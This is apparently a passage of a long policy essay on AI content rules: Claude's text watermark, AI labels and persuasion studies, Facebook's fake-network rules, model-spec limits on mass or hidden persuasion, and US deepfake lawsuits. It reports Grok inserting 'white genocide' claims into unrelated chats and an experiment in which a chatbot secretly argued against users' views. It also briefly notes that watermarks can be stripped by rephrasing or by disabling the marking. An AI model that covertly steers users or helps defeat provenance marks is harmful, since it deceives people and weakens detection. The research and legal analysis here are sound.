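Some writers objected to the method itself. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) called it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues. This objection is fair against a favoured-word scheme, which makes the model choose some words more often than it otherwise would. It is weaker against Claude's watermark, because a random number would have settled the choice between "grey" and "overcast" even without the watermark. When Google DeepMind used the technique on some of Gemini's responses,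 it found no significant difference in users' ratings.

Other users worried about what people would infer from the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could write its own press release, have Claude tidy it up and end up with an AI signature on it. Business Insider found dozens of posts from people who said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and interviewed four of them. Some of these customers feared trouble with clients or employers who restrict AI-assisted work. Subscription Insider reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it had seen no overall rise in cancellations.

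Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that watermarks will mainly harm people who use AI properly. He has no sympathy for cheats, but he worries that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no, and that people who dislike all AI will use it to accuse writers who only wanted help with editing.

Watermarks are easy to evade, which supports his argument. Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that someone can remove the watermark by having a model that doesn't add one rephrase the text. People who run an open model on their own computers can also switch off watermarking in the software that picks the words. A careful fraudster will do one of these things, while someone with nothing to hide probably won't bother.

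Anthropic's partial answer is that the detector may find nothing when Claude only corrects grammar, because nearly all the words are still the user's. But in a translation Claude chooses every word. A report written in English will probably pass if Claude only fixes its commas, while an equally original report written in Polish and translated by Claude may be flagged. The rule is neutral, but it affects people working in a second language more than others.

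The risk of public accusations that worries Masnick depends on who can use the detector. Anthropic currently limits access to eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers, educational institutions and some businesses that need to check their own output. Members of the public therefore cannot run someone's blog through it. A student accused by her university may also be unable to check the result herself, though Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Institutions should treat a positive result as a reason to ask how someone used Claude, because Anthropic warns that the result is not conclusive.

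Masnick also doubts that Anthropic had to apply the watermark worldwide, since websites routinely restrict features by country. But those restrictions depend on where the user is, and someone can generate text in Ohio and publish it in Paris. Raschka had the same doubt until a reader pointed out that the Act can apply to a provider based on where people use its output.

### What labels do to readers

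Another question is whether visible labels protect readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that were not widely debated, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

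The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made almost no difference. Support after reading differed by 0.11 points between the AI-label and no-label groups (95% confidence interval about −1.7 to 2.0). Support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, which was not statistically significant either. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so people had not simply missed it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

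The experiment has limits as a test of labelling laws. Its label, "Expert AI model", is more flattering than "AI-generated". The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages, so they did not test whether a label protects people from false claims. Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

Other experiments have found that labels affect how people rate a text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which participants judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, learning that advice came from AI made people rate its source as less competent but did not change their view of the advice or their intention to use it.

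These findings are compatible if a label changes people's opinion of the author more than it changes how much the message persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably match how much the messages changed their attitudes. Studies that ask readers how persuasive a text is may therefore overstate how much labels affect persuasion.

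AI labels have a clearer effect on whether people believe news headlines. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had produced the whole article without human help.

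Labels may also be weak protection against fake video. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes in which someone appeared to admit to wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but some participants who believed the warning still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

On this evidence, a label gives readers a fact they may want but does little to make a message less persuasive. It can also make accurate writing less credible. If labels become common, readers may treat unlabelled content as genuine, which would help anyone who uses a model that doesn't label its output to deceive them.

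### Whether a marking rule is neutral

A text watermark is the clearest case of a content-neutral form rule. The software marks a hymn, a recipe and an attack on the president in the same way, and nobody has to decide whether a text is political, satirical or deceptive. The model doesn't need to be trained to follow the rule, because the software adds the mark as it picks each word. A paired-prompt test might find a stronger signal in a long speech for one party than in a short one for the other, but the difference would come from the length. Under *Ward*, uneven effects like this or the one on translated reports do not make a rule content-based.

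The European duty on visible labels is less neutral. For deepfakes it depends on realism, but for text it applies only to matters of public interest. An AI-written column about a tax may need a label when an AI-written romance does not. In American terms, this is a rule based on topic, and it covers the speech that courts protect most strongly. The exception for editorial responsibility eases the duty, but it helps newspapers more than small campaign groups. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies can rely on their existing review procedures.

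A labeling rule can be challenged as compelled speech even if it applies to every subject. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that forcing people to say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, so it treated the law as content-based. An American law that made satirists write "AI-generated" across their cartoons would be open to the same challenge.

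There are two good replies. First, the Court added in *Riley* that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A statement that AI made a picture is a similar kind of fact, and it intrudes much less than figures that may put donors off. Second, courts review factual commercial disclosures more lightly under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a rule the Court confirmed in *Chiles*. That rule offers little support for a law that makes citizens label their political posts, and disclaimers required on political advertisements raise the same difficulty.

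The experiment on headlines makes the label harder to defend as purely factual. If readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, the label will mislead them about an article that a journalist wrote and Claude translated. A more exact label, such as "translated with AI", would address much of this objection. But a provider's software cannot write one reliably, because it cannot determine how much of the work the user did.

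The objection is weakest against hidden marks. A reader never sees a watermark, and few people would think a satirist endorses whatever a detector might find in his text. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but Claude's watermark does not threaten the satirist's anonymity because it shows only which model he used. A watermark containing his account number could identify him.

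These constitutional objections do not apply to the European Union or to a developer's voluntary marks. Users may still resent having their work carry a statement they did not choose to make, so a developer should tell them about the mark and what it can prove.

A model specification also has to cover requests to remove marks. If a user asks Claude to reword a paragraph Claude wrote, the new version will carry a new watermark, so there is little reason to forbid the request. If another company's model wrote the paragraph, Claude needs that company's key to tell whether it carries a watermark. Most people who want a paragraph reworded have innocent reasons, so a ban could apply only when the user reveals that he wants to fool a detector. Visible labels are easier to protect. A model that can edit video can see the words "AI-generated" on a realistic clip of a mayor, and it can refuse to crop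 them out whatever the mayor appears to be doing.

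## Rules on targeted, hidden and mass persuasion

A watermark can show that Claude probably wrote a letter to a newspaper, but not that one lobbyist had Claude write four hundred such letters and signed each with a different invented name. Some rules address this by restricting how people deliver a message, whatever it says. They forbid a sender to tailor a message to someone's weaknesses, use a false identity, fake widespread support, or insert an argument into an unrelated conversation. In May 2025, for example, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

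### Facebook's rule against fake networks

Social media companies developed this kind of rule before AI developers needed it. By 2018 Facebook had banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018), in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*, defined it as using linked accounts or Pages to deceive people about who the operators are and what they are doing. Most of the inauthentic activity they saw was financially motivated spam.

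A year later, Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the reasoning in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019). He wrote that most of what political manipulation campaigns post is not provably false and would be "acceptable political discourse" if it came from authentic audiences. Facebook therefore acted on the deceptive behaviour, whoever was behind it and whatever they said. For example, if a company ran fifty accounts for invented nurses who opposed a hospital merger, Facebook would remove the accounts because the nurses do not exist, even though a real nurse could post the same messages.

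Camille François, of the network analysis firm Graphika, divided disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). American public debate had concentrated on actors, and governments had concentrated on content, while technology companies had converged on behaviour. She used "behaviour" to mean the techniques, such as bots and paid engagement, that make a few people look like many.

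In one of her examples, the three came to light at different times. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a toxic chemical leak in Louisiana. Officials soon realised that it was a hoax, but it became clear only later that the accounts were coordinated. Platforms and the American government took a few more years to confirm that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran them. Outsiders can read posts but seldom have the data to detect coordination between accounts.

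A rule about behaviour also lets a company act without judging the message. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves. Later analysis found hate speech in the material, along with doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook did not have to decide whether the pictures were satire.

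### What the rule caught and missed

By May 2021 Facebook had reported more than 150 of these campaigns in more than 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021). JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes operations linked to ruling parties and governments in Cuba, Serbia and Bolivia that used fake accounts against the opposition. A rule enforced against governments as well as their critics is arguably somewhat even-handed.

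The rule did not cover people who coordinated under their own names. In 2021 Facebook extended its approach to groups of real accounts that worked together to break its other rules, as Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*. Since these groups had no fake accounts to penalize, Facebook had to find a breach of some other rule. Many of those rules concern what people say, so enforcement could again depend on content.

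It also did little about sincere believers. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) reports that it is persistently difficult to tell an orchestrated operation from the organic behaviour of an online crowd. If an operative starts a rumour and ten thousand people share it because they believe it, removing the operative's accounts leaves most of the posts in place.

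### The bias charges that remained

The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in 2020 that defining coordination and inauthenticity is "far from a value-free judgment call" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?*, 2020). Both are matters of degree. A union may send its members a script to post, and a politician's staff may write all his posts for him. A company has to decide how much coordination or ghostwriting counts as deception, and it could be more lenient with groups it likes.

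Facebook's rules did not depend only on behaviour either. In the same 2019 update, Gleicher announced that Facebook would apply its broadest enforcement to campaigns run by foreigners or governments, so the penalty depended on the actor. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy now applies "agnostic of content or ideology", but it also forbids governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from using official departments or embassies to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state. This clause is viewpoint-based, because an embassy may admit to the attack but not deny it. Meta has made another part of the policy more neutral by dropping a limit from its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which once covered only operations that primarily sought to manipulate public debate.

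Other complaints concerned enforcement. On Lawfare's podcast, Gleicher was asked about reports that Facebook was slower to remove dangerous content outside the United States. François found enforcement against deceptive behaviour opaque at all the major companies. *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, Maharasingam-Shah and King, 2020) reviewed two years of takedowns using what Facebook itself had published. Outsiders could see the networks that Facebook removed but not the ones it had examined and left alone, so they could not run an equivalent of a paired-prompt test.

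### One speech or a thousand invented voters

Model specifications apply the same idea before content reaches a platform. OpenAI's red lines, for example, rule out using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A council candidate's press officer might ask a model for a speech against a new bypass, to appear under the candidate's name. The model should write it. If she then asks for a thousand comments for the council's consultation page, each from a different resident with an invented name, street and grievance, the model should refuse, even though the comments make the same arguments as the speech. It should treat the same requests from the bypass's supporters in the same way.

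The rule works best if it depends on whether readers will believe in supporters who do not exist. A novelist who wants a dozen angry residents for a scene should still get them, because no reader will mistake them for real people. The rule should also leave room for a real resident who signs her own complaint "Worried of Mill Lane". François warns against banning pseudonyms, because they protect vulnerable people and a ban would do little to hinder well-funded operations.

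Hidden persuasion can also come from the model itself. In its February 2025 specification, OpenAI forbade the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. OpenAI's reason, which applies whether or not the steering works, was that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

### What a model can see from one conversation

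The model could easily refuse the press officer because she asked for all the comments at once. If she asks for one comment in each of a thousand separate conversations, every request looks like one from a resident who wants help with writing. The model usually can't see the other conversations, check who is asking or find out whether the comment is posted on the council's website. Refusing every request for a first-person comment would stop her, but it would also deny help to a great many real residents.

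| Method | What one conversation reveals | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to a person's weaknesses | Often a lot, since the user has to describe the person | The developer, if similar requests name many people |
| False identity | The name, but not whether the person exists or agreed | The platform or office that receives the message |
| Many fake accounts | Little, unless the user asks for the whole batch | The developer for the writing, the platform for the posting |
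| Argument slipped into an unrelated chat | The instruction, if a customer wrote one, but not a slant from training | Auditors who compare many answers |

Developers therefore enforce rules against scale and false identity through user accounts rather than through the model. OpenAI said in February 2025 that violations such as spamming and scamming are hard to address through model behaviour "because they are about how content is used after it is generated", and that it handles them mainly at the system level. If somebody later abuses a model's legitimate answer, OpenAI (2025) considers this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the user's account. A developer can look for thousands of near-identical requests, or for a group of accounts that share a payment card.

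Account monitoring also has drawbacks. The developer has to analyse its customers' conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. It can publish its rule but not the exact signs it looks for, because the lobbyist would then avoid them. Users therefore have to trust that it investigates both sides equally, which was the difficulty with Facebook.

Models can also fail to follow a rule when the conversation contains all the information they need to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79% for following OpenAI's specification, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation.

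### How much targeting adds

These rules assume that much of the harm comes from the method. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested part of that assumption in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then discussed an issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. On average, the persuasive conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

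Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers gave the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party, but no version added more than 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the prompts, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. On that estimate, personalisation added as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

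The extra claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But being false did not seem to make the claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy might therefore leave a model nearly as persuasive as before, though people would form fewer false beliefs.

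These results are evidence against a general fear of personalised political messages, but weaker evidence about crueller targeting that exploits a person's insecurities. The models had people's opinions and demographic details, but they had no record of, for example, a man's shame at leaving school at fifteen, and they did not try to use it against him. The experiments did not test anything like OpenAI's example of a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities.

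### The advantage of speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

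The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took roughly 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers then restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

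This suggests a form rule that no developer seems to have adopted: a cap on the length and speed of replies, similar to a limit on loudspeaker volume. In the experiment, such a cap reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, far more than removing personalisation would. But it would be a bad rule for most purposes. A cap on every reply would make the model much less useful to someone who wanted a long explanation of her pension, and a cap on political replies alone would depend on topic. Either cap would also protect people from persuasion partly by giving them less information.

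### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of these groups each had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

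The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On that measure, the hidden arguments gained about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero (−1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation gained 21 points.

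The gap is partly due to a lack of opportunities to raise the subject. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity does not explain the whole gap. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

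People in the open conversation changed their minds even though they rated the chatbot as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted about autumn did. Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though most of them could not have seen more than a few of its asides.

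These results don't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the two treatments also differed in length, frequency and timing, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. A smaller test in the same project is more worrying. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question somebody has asked may therefore change attitudes much more than an aside in a conversation about something else, though the comparison with basic income is rough because the topics differ.

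### What remains of the case for these rules

Rules that single out targeting or covertness look like weak protection against persuasion. A developer could ban personalised messages and hidden asides and still allow long, open, fact-filled conversations, which persuaded people most in these experiments. OpenAI's rule comes close to this by letting a model offer a wavering voter general arguments but not tailored ones.

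The case for the rule against hidden persuasion is stronger than the small measured effect of such persuasion suggests. The covert chatbot was restrained because it had to avoid suspicion. A company that did not mind being discovered could raise politics in every conversation, but then users and regulators would know it was trying to persuade people. Velez and colleagues point out that independent auditors could also detect a hidden campaign by repeating the same prompts over time and checking whether the chatbot's answers became more politicised. They add that even small effects could matter in a close election.

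Fake crowds have to be judged separately because none of these experiments tested them. A councillor who receives a thousand invented letters may find none of the arguments persuasive and still vote against the bypass because she believes a thousand residents care about it. The letters deceive her about a fact, much as a cloned voice deceives a listener about who is speaking. A rule against invented supporters is therefore easier to justify than one against tailored arguments, but it is also one of the hardest for a model to apply alone.

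Another reply, which does not depend on these numbers, is that deception is wrong even when it fails. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and receives disguised lobbying has had her trust abused, whether or not she changes her mind. The law punishes attempted fraud for a similar reason. This reply is convincing, but it supports a different rule from the one OpenAI wrote. It does not justify refusing a voter who openly asks a model to tailor its arguments to him, since nobody is deceiving him. To justify that refusal, OpenAI has to rely on the worry that impostors would make the same request. A rule based on deception should also cover every subject, which would make it content-neutral, because hidden advocacy for a mortgage lender abuses a user's trust as much as hidden advocacy for a mayor.

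## How courts have judged form rules in deepfake laws

Since 2023, several American states have passed laws against realistic AI fakes of politicians. Minnesota has also banned tools that make fake nude images of real people. Satirists, campaigners and xAI have sued to block these laws. The lawsuits test the laws' wording more rigorously than most company rules are ever tested, because the challengers' lawyers look for every harmless picture the wording covers by mistake.

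Federal judges have considered the free speech question in California, Hawaii and Montana, and the state lost each time, although Montana's loss is provisional. All three laws applied only to election material, unlike the general imitation rule among the four drafts, which protects footballers as well as governors. It is still unclear from these cases how a court would treat a rule like that.

| Law | Trigger | Classification | Scrutiny | Result |
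|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate | Content-, viewpoint- and speaker-based | Strict | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Election deepfakes on large platforms | Not decided | None applied | Blocked for X and Rumble under a federal immunity law |
| Minnesota election law | Realistic fake made without consent, meant to injure a candidate or influence an election | Not decided | None applied | Still in force |
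| Montana election law | Unlabelled AI depiction meant to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters | Content- and viewpoint-based | Strict | Blocked for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |
| Minnesota nudification law | Service that lets users make realistic nude images of identifiable people | Not decided | None applied | Paused during appeal, October 2026 |

### Two California laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video of an AI imitation of Kamala Harris saying things she had never said. Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so (Colloton 2026, *Kohls v. Ellison*). California's governor said that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and in September the state enacted two laws on election deepfakes.

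The first, AB 2839, let people sue users who posted or reposted prohibited deepfakes, and it required labels on satire, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). The ban began 120 days before an election. The plaintiffs' *Memorandum in support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes the law's conditions that the content be "materially deceptive" and likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects.

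The deception condition comes close to a form rule, but the harm condition treats fakes differently depending on whether they make a candidate look good or bad. A fake in which a candidate takes a bribe is likely to harm her prospects, while a fake in which she rescues a child from a river is not, even though both deceive voters about what she did.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024) accepted that the state had a valid interest in reliable elections, but held that the law was content-based and failed strict scrutiny. The court preferred counter-speech, in which people answer a misleading video with more speech. For now, Mendez left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings, the closest thing to a surviving form rule in these election cases.

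In August 2025 Mendez permanently enjoined AB 2839. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker". Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he considered election integrity a compelling interest but thought California had less restrictive ways to protect it. He also objected that the law both censored speech and compelled it, since satirists had to add a label.

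AB 2655 placed duties on platforms instead. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) records Mendez's holding that the statute violated Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal law generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez did not decide the free speech arguments, and Legal Newsline notes that the ruling covered only X and Rumble. The ruling therefore gives no evidence of how a court would classify a labelling duty. It may not help AI developers either, because Section 230 protects services that carry other people's content, and it is unsettled whether a model's output qualifies.

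### Minnesota's election law

Minnesota's law, passed in May 2023, is worded much more like a form rule. It defines a deepfake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct, when that speech or conduct never took place. Spreading one is a crime if the person knows or should know it is a deepfake, lacks the depicted person's consent, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies at certain times, including the 90 days before an election. A state or local candidate who breaks the law must forfeit the nomination or office.

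Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against both without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The court held that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not cover his labelled parodies, which a reasonable person would not take for real events. Franson did have standing. State officials argued that nobody would believe the unlabelled video, but there was evidence that a sitting governor and a United States senator had thought it realistic. She lost because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for.

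The law therefore remains in force because its opponents failed on procedural grounds, and a later case could still defeat it. It is somewhat less one-sided than California's because it can cover flattering fakes meant to influence an election as well as hostile ones. The consent condition brings back some of the imbalance, since a candidate will readily agree to a realistic video of himself rescuing a child but is very unlikely to agree to one that shows him abandoning her. If the aim is to protect voters from deception, his consent should make no difference, because a fake he approved can still deceive them.

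### How Montana's form rule came to take a side

Montana Code Annotated's *13-35-802. Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) applies in the 60 days before voting begins. It bars a person or group "working in an official election capacity" from paying for an election advertisement that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. They can avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer that the material "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In a video, the disclaimer must fill at least 4% of the picture's height.

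The problem lies in the definition in Montana Code Annotated's *13-35-801. Definitions* (2025), which covers both what the media looks like and why somebody made it. The media must appear to show something that did not happen, or give a "fundamentally different" impression from the original recording. The sponsor must also have meant to damage the candidate's or party's reputation, or to "otherwise deceive a voter".

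The part about appearance is mostly a form rule. The part about reputation brings in criticism, because most negative advertising is meant to damage an opponent's reputation. Montana's best defence is the final phrase, since a flattering fake can also deceive a voter. But either intention is enough to break the law. An official would have to show that a group meant to deceive voters to punish it for the fake river rescue, but could punish the same group for a fake bribe by showing that it meant to damage the candidate. Montana could reply that the word "otherwise" makes injury one kind of deception, but a single word is weak support for that reading in a law that can send people to prison.

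Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee tested the law with printed mailers. Two used AI to show candidates with pronoun pins and pride flags, to comment on legislation they had supported. *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026), filed on Bartel's behalf, describes another that showed a candidate holding a petrol pump, with banknotes pouring from the nozzle and the price given as "Arm" and "Leg". That candidate had voted for a higher petrol tax. The candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened investigations. A first violation can bring a civil penalty, and a second can bring up to six months in jail.

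Montana's law exempts satire and parody but does not define either. Just before the court hearing in August 2026, about four months after one of the complaints was filed, the Commissioner accepted that the mailers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026)), but the primary election was already over.

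Judge Susan Watters ruled that this promise did not end the case. On 16 September she held that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, so strict scrutiny applied. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law too loosely tailored to it, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports. The viewpoint finding probably rests on the reference to reputation. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) likewise describes the law as one about "negative political ads".

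The order is preliminary and protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a Supreme Court decision that limits how far an injunction can reach beyond the people who sued.

### A redraft without the reference to criticism

A neutral version would drop the sponsor's motive and keep the question of what viewers would believe:

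> "Deepfake" means an image, audio recording or video, created or altered by digital means, that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a candidate said or did something that the candidate did not say or do.

This wording also drops the test about a "fundamentally different" impression, which could cover pictures that nobody would take for real. A legislature could go further and replace "a candidate" with "a real person", and apply the rule all year to every kind of communication. The versions differ on unlabelled images paid for by a campaign group:

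| Image | Montana's text | Redraft for candidates | Redraft for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic photograph of a candidate wearing a pronoun pin she never wore, meant as criticism | Covered, unless it is satire | Covered | Covered |
| Candidate at a petrol pump priced "Arm" and "Leg" | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Realistic photograph of a candidate's invented river rescue | Covered if the group meant to deceive voters | Covered | Covered |
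| Realistic photograph of a union leader, who is not a candidate, taking cash | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The redraft treats the bribe and the rescue alike, and it doesn't cover the petrol pump, so nobody has to define satire to exempt it. It would still require a label on the pronoun pins, because some voters would think the candidate had worn such a pin. Bartel might well object to that as strongly as he did to the original law.

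The version for candidates would still face strict scrutiny under *Reed* because it singles out election speech. Watters might find it better tailored than the original, but a judge who shared Mendez's faith in counter-speech would probably strike it down too. The version for everyone doesn't single out a topic, but it also covers a realistic birthday video, and the state could no longer justify it by pointing to elections alone.

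Another objection is that the Constitution protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military honours, and refused to treat false statements as a general category of unprotected speech. A state defending the redraft would have to show that realistic fakes cause a harm that ordinary political lies do not. A fake recording gives people false evidence as well as a false claim, but the experiments on political deepfakes provide only mixed support for the state's case.

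Montana's disclaimer would also make Bartel tell readers that his own advertisement is false, even though he thinks it makes a fair point about a candidate's votes. A label reading "digitally altered image" would give readers the fact they need without calling the advertisement false. It would still be compelled speech, but much easier to defend.

A neutrally worded law can still be content-based if its purpose is content-based. The preamble to a 2024 committee draft from the Montana Legislature objected to "false, negative portrayals" that damage politicians' reputations. Deleting the phrase from the definition might therefore not be enough if challengers could show that legislators still wanted to protect themselves from criticism.

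### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The second Minnesota law, which only one legislator voted against, forbids companies to let users of their tools create a realistic image of an identifiable person with an intimate body part that the original picture does not show. It exempts services that require technical skill from the user, so it does not cover most conventional editing software. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that a company can be fined up to $500,000 for each violation.

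The law covers only nudity and applies regardless of the viewpoint expressed, so a court that treated it as a restriction on speech would probably call it content-based but viewpoint-neutral.

xAI sued in July 2026, a few days before the law took effect, and called it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The United States Justice Department backed the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes.

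On 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement of Minnesota's ban while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such a pause, so the order may reflect doubts about the law, but it gives little evidence of what those doubts are. The appeal is still undecided.

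One dispute is about strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. In an interview on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff said that a company could be liable even if the person in the image had consented, or if the company did not know about the use or had tried to prevent it. He worried that this would discourage companies from offering the technology at all. At $500,000 per violation, a company whose filter stops 999 of every 1,000 prohibited requests could still owe $500 million after a million such requests, so its safest course would be to refuse any edit of a person in a swimsuit.

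xAI also argues overbreadth. A court can strike down a law entirely on this ground if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged against its legitimate ones. Minnesota's ban has many legitimate applications, since the Constitution does not protect obscene material or sexual images of children. But it makes no exception for consent. An actress could not use such a service to add nudity to a scene she had agreed to, and a patient could not use one to preview the result of breast surgery.

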